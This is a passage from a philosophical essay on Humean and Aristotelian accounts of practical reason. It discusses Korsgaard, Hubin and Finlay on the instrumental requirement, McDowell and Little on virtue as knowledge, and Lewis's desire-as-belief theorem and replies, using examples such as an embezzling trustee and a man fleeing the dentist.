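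Foot answers that such a person is asking for a reason to do what he already has reason to do. If good reasoning in human beings includes giving weight to other people's claims, then nobody can offer him a further reason to reason well, and he shouldn't expect one. This is a fair answer, and Humeans would have to say something similar to a man who asked why he should take the means to his own ends. But it works only if giving weight to other people's claims is part of good *reasoning*, and the comparison with the oak shows at most that the embezzler has some defect as a human being. Hume could agree and say that the embezzler lacks a feeling of humanity.

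Evolutionary biology presents another problem, because it explains an oak's deep roots by natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more descendants, good or bad. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs, which makes their mothers ready to breed again sooner. Selection can also preserve two ways of life within one species. Some male bluegill sunfish stay small and build no nests, but dart into the nests of larger males to fertilise the eggs. A biologist would not call them defective. If human cheats have also reproduced successfully enough, an embezzler may not be defective in the way a badly rooted oak is.

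Foot anticipated part of this objection by distinguishing her use of "function" from the evolutionary one. Calling a feature an adaptation is a claim about the history of a species, whereas she was concerned with the part a feature plays in the life of its members now. This answers the part of the objection that relies on the lion's evolutionary history, but infanticide also plays a part in the lives of male lions now. And if we can't rely on history or averages to tell us what belongs to the human form of life, it is unclear how we could establish that honesty does and fraud doesn't. Honesty does help people to live well together, but someone who gives that as the reason already has a view about which ways of living are good, and that view doesn't come from biology.

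*Phronesis as Ethical Expertise* calls this approach naturalism of first nature, and groups Hursthouse with Foot and Thompson. On Hursthouse's version, we work out what a good life is by considering how to promote four biological goods typical of human beings as social animals. The article contrasts this with a naturalism of second nature, which Julia Annas and McDowell defend. Second nature consists of the habits of thought and feeling people acquire through upbringing. For McDowell, a good upbringing enables someone to see that a client's trust is a reason not to cheat him. She can question this later, but only by relying on other things she has learned to value.

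McDowell's version avoids both objections because he doesn't try to derive reasons from facts about a species, but he also gives up the hope of an independent standard. A family of swindlers could bring up its children to see a trusting stranger as an opportunity, and the children could check this outlook against their other values and find nothing wrong with it. McDowell would say that they had a bad upbringing and that people with a good one can see this, but the children would say the same about him.

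## Whether means-end reasoning can stand alone

Wiggins, McDowell and Foot each argued that practical reason includes more than finding means. Other critics attack the Humean account of means-end reasoning itself, which Humeans had thought was secure. On that account, the requirement to take the means to one's ends must be a standard that people can fail to meet. It must also be neutral about ends, so that we can use it to assess the embezzler's plans without assessing their goal. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that no requirement could meet both conditions. Warren Quinn argues that a bare inclination gives nobody a reason for anything, including taking the means to satisfy it.

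The Humean must also defend the requirement carefully, because it applies to people whatever they desire. As Finlay explains in *Against All Reason?*, rationalists argue that anyone who accepts one such requirement has no principled ground for refusing to consider others.

### A requirement that nobody could break

Suppose a man wants to keep his teeth. His dentist has told him he will lose several unless he has his gums treated this week, and he believes her. He has the money and a free afternoon. On the last day she can see him, he walks as far as the surgery, thinks of the needle, and goes to the cinema instead.

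Suppose a man who wants to keep his teeth has a dental appointment on Thursday, but turns back at the surgery door to avoid the needle and goes to the cinema. Most people would say that he has failed to take the means to his end. Korsgaard asks how a Humean can say so. On her reading of Hume, a person's end is whatever he wants most, and his actions show what that is. In that case, the man's end on Thursday was to avoid the needle, and going to the cinema was a good way to avoid it. If he had gone in, his end would have been to keep his teeth, and he would have taken the means to that. He satisfies the requirement to take the means to his end whatever he does, so the requirement can't help him decide whether to go in.

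To escape this, the Humean must separate the man's ends from what he actually pursues, and Korsgaard considers two ways of doing so. The Humean could count as the man's ends only what he has reason to want, but that would judge ends by a standard of reason, which the Humean set out to avoid. Or the Humean could distinguish what the man really wants from what he happens to want at the door. That psychological distinction alone doesn't make his retreat a mistake. The Humean has to add that he ought to follow the real desire over the passing one, and Korsgaard says that this "ought" already goes beyond instrumental rationality.

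Korsgaard concludes that the instrumental principle can't stand alone, and that we are not required to take the means to our ends unless there are also ends we are required to have. In a passage that Finlay quotes, she says that someone who wills an end makes a kind of law for himself, which also applies on later occasions, including when he is tempted to give up. On this view, when the man decided to save his teeth, he not only noticed that he wanted them more than he dreaded the needle but also committed himself to them as worth some discomfort, and on Thursday he broke that commitment. Korsgaard adds that if he let every difficulty or fear derail him, he would never really will anything. He would be moved by one desire after another and would not exist as an agent.

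This last claim proves less than she needs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brunero and Kolodny point out that a single lapse doesn't put anyone's agency at risk. The threat of losing it may give the man a reason to follow through fairly often, but not a reason to go in on this particular Thursday. Finlay also asks why a person couldn't reasonably choose not to be an agent of this kind, since Buddhists and existentialists reject a lasting self. But the argument that the Humean requirement can't be broken doesn't rely on the claim about agency, so the Humean still has to answer it.

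### Ends that outlast a failure to act

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees that an unbreakable rule would be useless. He compares it to the commands of the king in *The Little Prince*, who orders only what will happen anyway. But he blames the doctrine of *revealed preference* rather than the Humean theory. On that doctrine, preferring one thing to another simply is choosing it, or being disposed to choose it.

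Hubin uses an example to show how little anyone could criticise if this doctrine were true. Arnold pays a dollar to sit in a spa's Jacuzzi, another to move to the sauna, a third for the swimming pool, and a fourth to return to the Jacuzzi. Nobody thinks he is a fool, because he wanted a while in each. Yet he behaves just like the trustee with circular preferences, who pays a dealer for one exchange after another. We think the trustee is irrational only because we assume we know something about what he wants beyond what his choices show.

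Once the Humean drops the doctrine, the man can still have an end that he failed to act on. At the cinema he is too worried about his teeth to follow the film. He would have been relieved if a friend had pushed him through the dentist's door, and the next morning he telephones to ask whether it is too late. All this is evidence of what he wants that doesn't depend on what he did on Thursday.

A Humean can therefore criticise both a person's conduct and many of her ends. Hubin's example is Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She may keep saying things that start quarrels she doesn't want, so that her conduct doesn't serve her ends. Or she may pursue harmony because she believes it will make her mother less overbearing, when only standing up to her would. In that case her own final end counts against pursuing harmony. A Humean could even advise her to give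 up the final end, if it is hopeless and takes up time she could spend on her other ends. But a Humean can't call a final end irrational in itself. Hubin thinks that anyone who demands that a Humean do so is assuming from the start that the Humean is wrong.

This is a good answer to the charge that nobody could break the requirement. Hubin deals more quickly with the other charge, that the Humean must add that people ought to pursue what they really want. He says this adds nothing, because the Humean theory claimed it all along. That is true, but the theory makes two claims. The first is that reasons pass from ends to means, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that reasons depend on desires, which isn't a claim about means. Brunero and Kolodny observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if the first claim were the only truth about practical reason, there would apparently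 be no reasons to pass on. So Korsgaard is right that the means-end principle needs another principle alongside it, but philosophers still dispute whether that principle has to be a standard for judging ends.

### Where the chain of reasons stops

Hubin thinks the basic norm of means-end reasoning needs no further justification, and he draws on an analogy from the philosophy of law. A parking regulation is valid because a council made it under a statute, and the statute is valid because a legislature passed it in the proper way. The chain ends in some basic rule about what counts as law. Hans Kelsen thought this rule had to be valid too, and said that its validity was presupposed. H. L. A. Hart held instead that the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid. People accept it, and calling any other rule valid means that it meets the basic rule's tests. Asking whether the basic rule is itself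 valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is correct.

In the same way, Hubin says, the man's desire to keep his teeth is a brute fact about him, neither advisable nor inadvisable in itself. Going to the dentist is rationally advisable for him because being rationally advisable just *is* being related in the right way to such facts, and the requirement neither has nor needs a deeper ground.

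As a result, "rationally advisable" now means rather little. On Hart's view, somebody can admit that he has a legal reason to do something and correctly think it unimportant. Hubin accepts the parallel. He can call an action rationally advisable for someone without recommending it, and he says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. He could therefore say that stealing was rationally advisable for the embezzler without defending the theft. But his opponents can agree that the theft was rationally advisable in this sense, because it best served what the embezzler valued, and still hold that he overlooked a reason of another kind. Hubin would deny that this was a criticism from the embezzler's own point of view, but his opponents never claimed that it was.

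A Humean who finds this too thin might try to ground the requirement in a further desire, such as the man's desire to be someone who follows through. Brunero and Kolodny use a story by Lewis Carroll to explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy why this wouldn't help. A Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true the conclusion must be true, but the Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion. Similarly, someone who doesn't apply means-end reasoning to his ends won't apply it to the new end of following through.

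Peter Railton concludes that instrumental rationality isn't just another end that we could drop. He argues that a person who asks whether being rational would serve his ends has already shown some commitment to being rational. Honesty seems different, since asking what honesty would do for me doesn't commit me to being honest. This gives the Humean only limited support, because the person might regard means-end reasoning as a capacity he has rather than one of his ends, and he could then still ask why he should exercise it.

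### Coherence without a command

A more modest reply to Korsgaard is that the requirement is only one of coherence. The man breaks it if he intends to keep his teeth and believes that to keep them he must now intend to have the treatment, but doesn't intend to have it. The requirement is narrow. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dentist intends to take out your tooth and believes that she can't do so without hurting you. She must intend to use her instruments, but she needn't intend to hurt you, because the tooth will come out whether she intends the pain or not. And if the man thought that treatment next month would do just as well, he could sit in the cinema without being incoherent.

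On the usual version of the means-end requirement, a man who intends to save his teeth and believes that he must have gum treatment to do so can comply in three ways. He can decide to have the treatment, give up on saving his teeth, or stop believing that the treatment is necessary. Philosophers call this a *wide-scope* requirement. They prefer it to a narrow-scope requirement, on which everyone who intends an end ought to intend the means. On the narrow-scope version, a ruler who intends to stay in power, and believes that he must intend to kill his rival to do so, ought to intend to kill him. The wide-scope requirement allows him to resign instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* records the objection that the wide-scope requirement treats all three ways of becoming coherent as equally good. It would surely be worse for the man to talk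 himself into believing that his gums are fine than to have the treatment.

Coherence of this kind doesn't depend on whether teeth are worth keeping, so the requirement stays neutral, and people can fail to meet it. But the Humean may have to give up the requirement's authority, because it is hard to say what reason the man has to be coherent. Michael Bratman suggests that we have an intrinsic reason to govern our own lives, and that coherence is part of governing them. A Humean who thinks that all reasons come from desires can't accept this as it stands. Joseph Raz holds that incoherence shows only that someone isn't functioning well, which may not matter on a given occasion. For example, if a man can't rid himself of the intention to kill his boss, there is nothing valuable in his being efficient about it.

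Broome (2021) complains in *Rationality versus normativity* that philosophers often confuse being rational with doing what one ought to do. His example is Williams, who supposed that people who insist on an external reason are accusing the agent of irrationality. So the coherence requirement does not support the Humean thesis that reasons depend on desires.

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, takes a position between Korsgaard and the Humeans. He agrees with Korsgaard that people have a power of choice that desires and beliefs don't explain, but he rejects her view that choosing an end commits a person to its value. He explains the requirement by the beliefs that intentions involve. If the man intends to keep his teeth, he believes that he can. He also believes that he can't unless he intends to have the treatment, and he is aware that he doesn't intend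 to have it. These beliefs can't all be true. Cleverness is therefore possible on this account, since a person could choose an end that he thinks worthless and still be consistent and efficient in pursuing it.

One difficulty is that the man may not have noticed that he hasn't formed an intention to go, in which case his beliefs don't conflict. Another is that his failure becomes a mistake about what is true, but what seems wrong is that he won't go in. A Humean who confines reason to truth and falsehood might accept that. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* rejects both explanations and treats coherence as part of practical rationality that can't be reduced to consistent belief or a moral command.

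### Doing without the requirement

Finlay suggests that the Humean should give up the means-end requirement. He agrees with Korsgaard that it must be possible to disobey a command of reason, and adds that the command must be so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly object to it. He argues that no version of the means-end requirement meets both conditions.

People can disobey a requirement to take the means to whatever they *desire*, but that requirement isn't reasonable. Suppose someone values world peace and believes that only slaughtering half the world's population would bring it about. He isn't irrational if he refuses to kill anyone and goes on valuing peace. A requirement to take the means to what we *intend* is reasonable, but Finlay thinks that nobody can disobey it, because intending to keep one's teeth means intending to do what keeping them takes. If a man believes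 that he must see the dentist now to keep his teeth, and turns away at the door, he no longer intends to keep them, although he may wish he could.

Finlay says the same about a smoker who has resolved to give up. One more cigarette is compatible with giving up tomorrow, so he isn't yet refusing a necessary means. If he resolves never to smoke again after a certain time, Finlay can't imagine him lighting up later while he still has this intention. He will have abandoned it or fooled himself, perhaps by telling himself that it is still earlier in the Pacific time zone. Korsgaard's example is a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when the moment comes. Finlay says that by then she is no longer resolved to ride at all.

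This is convincing about the smoker, but less so about someone who stands for ten minutes with his hand on the surgery door. Finlay allows that terror can freeze a person's muscles while the intention remains, but this man then walks to the cinema without difficulty. He may have lost his intention on the pavement, or he may have kept it and acted against it. Finlay's argument needs the intention to lapse every time, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle whether it did. Guilt in the cinema wouldn't, since, as Finlay observes in reply to Raz, people also feel guilty about ends that they merely desire or think they ought to have willed.

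Finlay keeps the word "ought" but makes it relative to an end. The man ought to go in to keep his teeth, and he ought to go to the cinema to avoid the needle. No further "ought" of pure reason decides between them. Adapting Hume's account of calm passions, Finlay suggests that we call people irrational when a passing feeling defeats their stable desires, as when an angry footballer commits a foul and loses his team the match. This explains why we criticise the man, but the criticism rests on his own stable desires and has no authority beyond them.

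Finlay therefore gives up more than Hubin does. Humeans usually give the embezzler credit for taking the necessary means to his ends, but Finlay can't if nobody can knowingly refuse the necessary means to what he intends. The embezzler's ability then consists in knowing a great deal about means and having steady desires, which is perhaps a fair description of him.

### The man who turns on radios

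In *Putting Rationality in Its Place*, Quinn imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good in a radio's being on. Hubin quotes Quinn's verdict that this state doesn't give him "even a prima facie reason to turn on radios", including those he could turn on without giving anything up. But if a desire is just a state that disposes us to act, Quinn has described a desire, and a Humean ought to say that it gives him a reason. Quinn argues that wanting something seems to give us reasons only because we normally see something good in what we want.

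Elizabeth Anscombe had made a related demand in *Intention* (1957). She imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud but doesn't want it for anything. She thought we would then try to find out what seemed desirable about it to him. The answer needn't be impressive. The mud might be a symbol, he might find it delightful, or he might want something to call his own. Anscombe asks whether we can understand him as wanting the mud, while Quinn asks whether wanting it would give him a reason.

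Humeans sometimes answer with John Rawls's example of an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass on well-kept lawns. Rawls thought a life plan built around counting grass could be rational for this man. But the man enjoys counting, so he could meet Anscombe's requirement, and he isn't much like the man with the radios.

Hubin replies to Quinn that a disposition to act isn't enough for a desire, and that no Humean he knows of has claimed it is. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings or to become tongue-tied in front of celebrities, but nobody thinks they value doing so. Someone who wants a thing also tends to enjoy the thought of it, notice chances to get it, and regret missing them. Suppose the man with the radios delights in imagining a street where every radio is playing, walks home past the electrical shop to look in the window, and is sorry if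 the sets there are silent. It would then be odd, but no longer absurd, to say that he has some reason to turn one on.

Whether this lets evaluation back in depends on whether the Humean adds attention or pleasure. If the man merely keeps noticing radios, as a person who is afraid of spiders keeps noticing spiders, his attention doesn't give him a reason. If he notices something about them that seems to count in favour of turning them on, he already sees the action as worth doing. Pleasure suits the Humean better, because a dog can be delighted to see its lead without having a view about whether walks are good. But a critic will say that the man's reason is now the enjoyment he would get. If the picture delights him but he knows that actual radios never please him, the critic will say that he has no reason to turn one on. The Humean can reply that people also want their grandchildren to prosper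 after their own death, and expect no enjoyment from that. But most of us think that prosperous grandchildren are a good thing, so the example doesn't show that wanting is enough by itself.

Hubin suspects that Quinn would have asked, whatever anyone added to the disposition, why the whole state should give a reason. He again answers that the explanation of reasons ends with some fact about the agent. In his own version of the theory, though, that fact is what she *values* for its own sake, and valuing something is very close to seeing it as good. Hubin regards valuing as a contingent state of the agent, but concedes that not everybody agrees. On balance, the replies seem to make reasons depend on evaluation after all, but only on the agent's own. Humeans therefore lose the simple picture in which reason serves any urge, but this doesn't give their critics a way to tell whether what someone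 values is worth valuing.

### Seen as good, or good

Even if both objections succeed, they rule out only a planner who sees nothing worthwhile in his ends. The embezzler does see something worthwhile in his. If Anscombe asked him what was desirable about a house by the sea, he could mention the morning light and never having to answer the telephone. Unlike the man at the surgery, he chose an end and kept to it through years of tedious work and visits from the auditor. If willing an end requires a commitment to it as worth pursuing, he has shown that commitment.

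Korsgaard makes the stronger claim that some ends are required. But the man at the surgery can fail by his own standard as long as he thinks his teeth are worth the discomfort, whether or not he is right. A burglar who plans a job for months and then loses his nerve fails in the same way, even though it is good that he fails. To show that everyone must have certain ends, Korsgaard needs another argument. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* describes one, a regress argument meant to connect an agent's autonomy with Kant's principle that we must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. If the argument works, the embezzler's treatment of his clients is a mistake of reason, but many philosophers doubt that it works because of G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso with a coherent code of his own.

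The idea that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means to it can't replace the requirement of means-end coherence. Brunero and Kolodny, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagine a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button would start it. He has a reason to press the button if desires supply reasons, but presumably has none if only valuable ends do. Both views can accept that reasons for ends are also reasons for means, and on both the madman is coherent when he intends to press the button.

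## Whether judging something good can come apart from wanting it

The embezzler sees something good in what he wants, and an Aristotelian thinks he would want something better if he saw more clearly. To test this idea, suppose the honest trustee lost all concern for her clients but kept everything she knows about how to treat them, including that treating them well is good. If knowing that it is good and wanting to do it are two states, this is possible in principle, and she would have a wise person's knowledge without a wise person's values. If they are one state, she can't lose her concern without losing some of the knowledge too, and the embezzler's indifference is a kind of ignorance.

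### Two directions of fit

Humeans think there are two states, with what Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls a strict divide between them.

In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), Lewis considers an apparent counterexample. Your department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. It looks as if a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you also desire to hire the best candidate. This desire is cold, whereas your desire for Neiss's company is warm, but Humeans do not claim that only warm desires can move us.

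Lewis's cold desires are much like Hume's calm passions. If your vote is the only evidence for the cold desire, the Humean seems to have made it up to save the theory, and the same suspicion arises about calm passions. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare make a similar point about Michael Smith's version of the theory, that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then of course every action has a desire behind it. A Humean therefore has to say what a desire is before claiming that every action requires one.

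Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, distinguishes beliefs from desires by developing an idea of Anscombe's. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list doesn't match his basket, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. The two lists could contain the same words, but they have opposite *directions of fit*. A belief is like the detective's list, and a desire is like the shopper's.

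Smith replaces the comparison with a difference in how beliefs and desires behave. Roughly, when a person perceives that *p* is false, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes the person to make *p* true. If the trustee believes that a client's pension form is in the post and then sees it on her desk, she stops believing it. If she wants the form to be in the post, she still wants this after seeing it on her desk, and she gets up to look for a stamp. These are only tendencies, because people cling to some beliefs against the evidence and give up some desires once they look hopeless.

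Smith's argument for the Humean theory is then short:

1. A person who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. To be in a state that the world has to fit is to have a desire.

So a motivating reason always includes a desire. The argument is convincing, but an opponent can accept all three steps and still ask why the desire couldn't also be a belief. The Humean answers that no single state could behave as both. If one state were both a belief and a desire that the form is in the post, then when the trustee saw the form on her desk, that state would have to tend to disappear, as a belief would, and also tend to stay, as a desire would.

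### Besires

J. E. J. Altham gave the name *besire* to a single state that is both a belief and a desire. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, besire theorists hold that beliefs, especially moral beliefs, can sometimes motivate by themselves because they have both directions of fit.

The argument about the form on the desk shows only that a state can't have both directions of fit towards the *same* content. Besire theorists can say that the contents differ: the trustee is in a single state that is both a belief that her client's confusion calls for a pause and a desire to pause. Noticing that she is still talking doesn't count against the belief, so the state persists and she stops. If she learns that the client was only hard of hearing, not confused, the state disappears, and she no longer desires to pause. In neither case does the state have to both persist and disappear.

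The possibility of such a state doesn't show that anyone has ever been in one. A Humean can describe the trustee equally well as having a belief and a desire that normally come and go together. A case in which the belief stays and the desire goes would distinguish the two descriptions, because it would show that the belief and the desire were two states all along.

### What the virtuous person sees

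McDowell gives the best-known account of moral knowledge that motivates people by itself. He holds that the way a virtuous person sees a situation is enough to explain why she acts as she does, so the explanation doesn't need a separate desire to help.

McDowell's claim about silencing makes this more than a verbal point. The trustee who longs for her clients' money each time she opens the accounts sees a reason to take it and a stronger reason to leave it, so she leaves it. The honest trustee knows just as well what the money would buy, but to her this is no reason at all to steal. So the two women see the situation differently, although neither takes the money.

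Complete silencing is hard to believe in some cases. Aristotle says that the better a brave man's life is, the more the thought of death pains him, because he has more to lose. Such a man seems to feel the full force of a reason to run. McDowell can reply that the loss may grieve him without counting in favour of running. The example of a parent who gives a child a kidney makes this reply more plausible. She may dread the operation and mind the scar, but never treat the scar as a reason not to donate.

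The incontinent person poses a difficulty, since he seems to see what the virtuous person sees but acts differently. McDowell answers that he doesn't quite see it, because his desire to do otherwise clouds his perception. Similarly, in Book 7 Aristotle compares people in the grip of appetite to drunks who can recite the verses of Empedocles, and to beginners who can string together the sentences of a science but don't yet know it, because it takes time to become part of them. A trustee with her hand on the false invoice may likewise say "I know this is wrong" without fully knowing it.

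Temptation often does work like this. People who are about to do what they think they shouldn't tend to dwell on the attraction and think only vaguely about the rest, and many of them would stop if they had to face a client. But not every lapse involves a clouded view. The novel reader who puts off a conference paper may see clearly how another hour of reading will set the paper back. McDowell must also say that the self-controlled trustee's view is clouded, although she never takes a penny and could explain exactly why. If the only sign of clouding is that a person feels tempted, then no case could count against his claim that clear sight always moves us, and the claim is empty. It can be tested only if there are other signs, for example that the tempted trustee is slower to notice a client's worry, or forgets it sooner.

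### Depression and despair

Depression is in one way a better test than temptation of whether someone can judge something good without wanting it. A tempted person has a strong desire that could cloud her judgment, while depression removes motivation without adding a rival desire. Depression is also a better test than psychopathy, because nobody doubts that the person fully understood what was good before she fell ill.

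Suppose the honest trustee becomes depressed after her brother's death. She has to send off a widow's pension form by Friday. She knows the widow will lose several months' income if it is late, and says so. When her assistant remarks that the pension office will surely make an exception, she corrects him. But she leaves the form on her desk until Saturday.

Michael Stocker drew attention to cases of this kind in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). He thought that tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can leave someone less and less moved by what is good without her believing that there is less good to achieve. But if a trustee in despair had come to believe that nothing she did would help anyone, or that no human life was worth the trouble, her judgment would have changed along with her motivation, so her case would not show whether the two can separate. Stocker's argument depends on cases in which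 the trustee still thinks that the form matters but lacks the will to act.

Smith later used such cases to argue against besires. If the trustee's judgment that she ought to send the form stayed the same when she became ill, but she no longer wanted to send it, then the judgment and the desire are distinct.

Margaret Little replied in *Virtue as Knowledge* (1997) that this misses what a follower of McDowell claims, which is that the virtuous person's full appreciation of a situation brings motivation with it. He doesn't claim this of every judgment that something is good, since that would be false of incontinent people too. So he can agree that the depressed trustee still judges correctly but deny that she still appreciates the widow's need as she used to. The Humean will insist that her understanding hasn't changed. According to Little, this assumes that understanding and being moved are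 separate, which is the point in dispute. She concludes that the philosophy of mind doesn't refute the view that virtue is knowledge, and that we have to decide about it on wider grounds.

Little is right that the case doesn't refute McDowell. But it makes his view harder to defend, because he must now say that two people who know the same facts, draw the same inferences and give the same advice differ in what they appreciate. Both sides can also explain her recovery. Suppose she takes medicine and a month later is sending off forms as before, having learned nothing new about widows. A Humean will say that the medicine restored her desires. McDowell's follower can compare it to a cataract operation, which lets people see again without teaching them any facts. It would count slightly in McDowell's favour if people who recover say that other people's troubles had seemed flat or distant, and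 slightly against him if they say that they saw everything but couldn't act.

The depressed trustee also may not have lost her desire at all. She may lie awake ashamed about the form, and be relieved to hear that the assistant has posted a copy. By the test that Hubin applies to the man who fled the dentist, this would be evidence that she still wants the widow to have her money. If so, she has kept both her judgment and her desire, but lost the power to act on them. Stocker's argument therefore requires someone who judges that the form matters but wouldn't be relieved to hear it had been posted. Such people probably exist, but far fewer depressed people fit that description, and it is less obvious that those who do still fully appreciate the widow's need.

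### Lewis's theorem

Illness is irrelevant to the claim that *rational* people want things to the extent that they think them good. Lewis thought he could refute this claim mathematically, using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns every proposition a desirability and a *credence* (a degree of belief between 0 and 1). In *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996, Lewis (1999) restates Hume's view in these terms as the claim that our actions serve our values according to our credences.

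The *Desire-as-Belief* thesis says that every rational person desires any proposition *A* exactly as much as she is confident that *A* would be good. In symbols, *V(A)* = *C(A°)*, where *V(A)* is how much she desires *A* on a scale from 0 to 1, *A°* (pronounced "A halo") is the proposition that *A* would be good, and *C(A°)* is her credence in *A°*. The thesis ignores degrees of goodness.

Suppose one of the honest trustee's clients may move in with his daughter, and the trustee has no idea whether he will or whether it would be good. She gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. Then a colleague who knows the family says, "Either he's moving in with her or he ought to be." This excludes one combination. Under *conditionalisation*, the standard rule for learning, she drops it and scales up the other three in proportion. Later she hears that he is moving, which excludes another.

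| | At first | After the remark | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| He moves, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| He moves, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| He stays, but moving would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| He stays, and moving would not be good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total credence that moving is good | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

According to the thesis, her desire that he move must have strength 2/3 after the remark and 1/2 after the news. But Lewis also assumes that merely learning that *A* is true doesn't change how desirable *A* is, which critics call *Invariance*. On this assumption, the news that the client is moving should have left her desire at 2/3.

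The general argument has the same steps. The thesis implies that once a person has learned *A*, her desire for *A* equals *C(A° given A)*. Invariance implies that this desire is the same as before she learned *A*, when it equaled *C(A°)*. So *C(A° given A)* must equal *C(A°)* for every rational person. This holds in the first column, where both are 1/2. In the second column, *C(A°)* has risen to 2/3, but *C(A° given A)* is still 1/2. So a person who satisfied the thesis at first violates it after learning in the ordinary way. Lewis concludes that we should give up the thesis rather than the rule for learning. Loosening the thesis, so that desire only has to be close to credence or proportional to it, doesn't help. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) points out that the gap between the two can be large.

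Lewis has a reason for accepting invariance. In this theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average value of the specific ways it could come true, each weighted by its credence given the proposition. Learning *A* doesn't alter any credence given *A*, so it could change the average only by changing the value of those specific ways. Lewis thinks it can't, because each one includes its own hypothesis about what is good. He asks how good it would be if pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer terribly forever. He answers that it would be good, since that is part of the supposition, although he thinks the supposition has almost no chance of being true.

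### Replies to the theorem

Huw Price replied in 1989 that an opponent of Hume should match the desire for *A* to the credence that *A* is good, conditional on *A*, so that *V(A)* = *C(A° given A)*. The trustee decides how much she wants the client to move by supposing that he does and asking how likely it is that his moving is good. In the table, that probability is 1/2 in every column, so the conflict disappears.

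Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer as follows. Price's equation amounts to saying that people want *A* to the extent that they expect something *objectively* good, and the same for everyone, to happen if *A* is true. Lewis said that this was anti-Humean but "not the right form of anti-Humeanism", because he was arguing against a more modest opponent, who allows that two rational people with the same evidence may want different things. Campbell replies that Price needn't suppose a single good for everyone, since each person could measure outcomes by a different proposition. He also argues that if the thesis is true, *C(A°)* is really a conditional credence, so Lewis begs the question when he treats *A* and *A°* as independent. Campbell admits that some of Lewis's earlier results, if correct, rule out any proposition that behaves like this.

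The original thesis has a simpler fault, which doesn't depend on Invariance. It equates how good you think something is with how sure you are that it is good. Stefánsson and Bradley refute it with an example in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016; draft 2015). Two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are nearly certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the thesis your desire to save her is close to 1. But you think saving both is about twice as desirable, so your desire to save both should be close to 2, and a credence can't exceed 1.

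Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this by matching desire to *expected goodness*. If *Gᵢ* is the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*, then *V(A)* is the sum of each *i* multiplied by *C(Gᵢ given A)*. Suppose the trustee thinks that if the client moves, things are equally likely to turn out good to degree 8 or to degree 2. Then she should desire to degree 5 that he move. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this. The formula doesn't settle whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, so they will still disagree about that. However, Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that the formula and three other reasonable conditions can all be true only in trivial cases.

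Hájek and Pettit instead question whether "good" has a fixed meaning. What "I am hungry" means depends on who says it, and perhaps the same is true of "it would be good if he moved". On one old theory, it means that the speaker approves of his moving. If the proposition the sentence expresses can change with the trustee's state of mind, the 2/3 and the 1/2 in the table need not be credences in the same proposition, so there is no contradiction. Lewis had foreseen this reply and called it too easy, because with enough freedom we can nearly always find *some* proposition whose credence matches a given desire. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious theories tie evaluative words to the agent for other reasons. For example, some consequentialists say that the right act is the one that maximises goodness as the agent expects it.

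This helps some opponents of Hume, but not Aristotelians. If "good" only reports the speaker's approval, the embezzler says something true when he calls his life of leisure good, and a client who calls it bad doesn't contradict him. Hájek and Pettit suggest that if we assume our minds work alike, a difference in approval is a sign that one of us has made a mistake. The embezzler would probably reject that assumption.

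Stefánsson and Bradley reject Invariance itself because, they argue, it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using. Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome news would be, with uninformative news set at zero. Suppose a client's survival of an operation would be 100 units better than his death. If survival has a probability of 0.5, the news that he has survived is worth 50 and the news that he has died is worth −50. If survival has a probability of 0.9, the figures are 10 and −90, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0. Once his survival is certain, news of it is worth nothing. Learning that something is true therefore changes its desirability. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* compares this with Socrates' remark in the *Symposium* that we desire only what we lack.

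The difference of 100 stays the same, so someone who believes in objective value can accept these changes without thinking that survival has become less good. But the trustee will surely say that she cares about the client's survival as much after the operation as before it. She means something closer to the fixed difference than to Jeffrey's changing number, and the reply doesn't show that Invariance fails for caring in this sense. The draft also answers Lewis's case of the fully specific possibilities. His argument requires some of them to include claims about their own goodness, but someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without believing in such self-referring propositions.

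Another reply is to doubt that the theorem applies to people. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, by Byrne and Hájek, argues that an opponent of Hume can either adopt a causal version of decision theory or say that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised rational agents.

### The theorem and Aristotle's wise person

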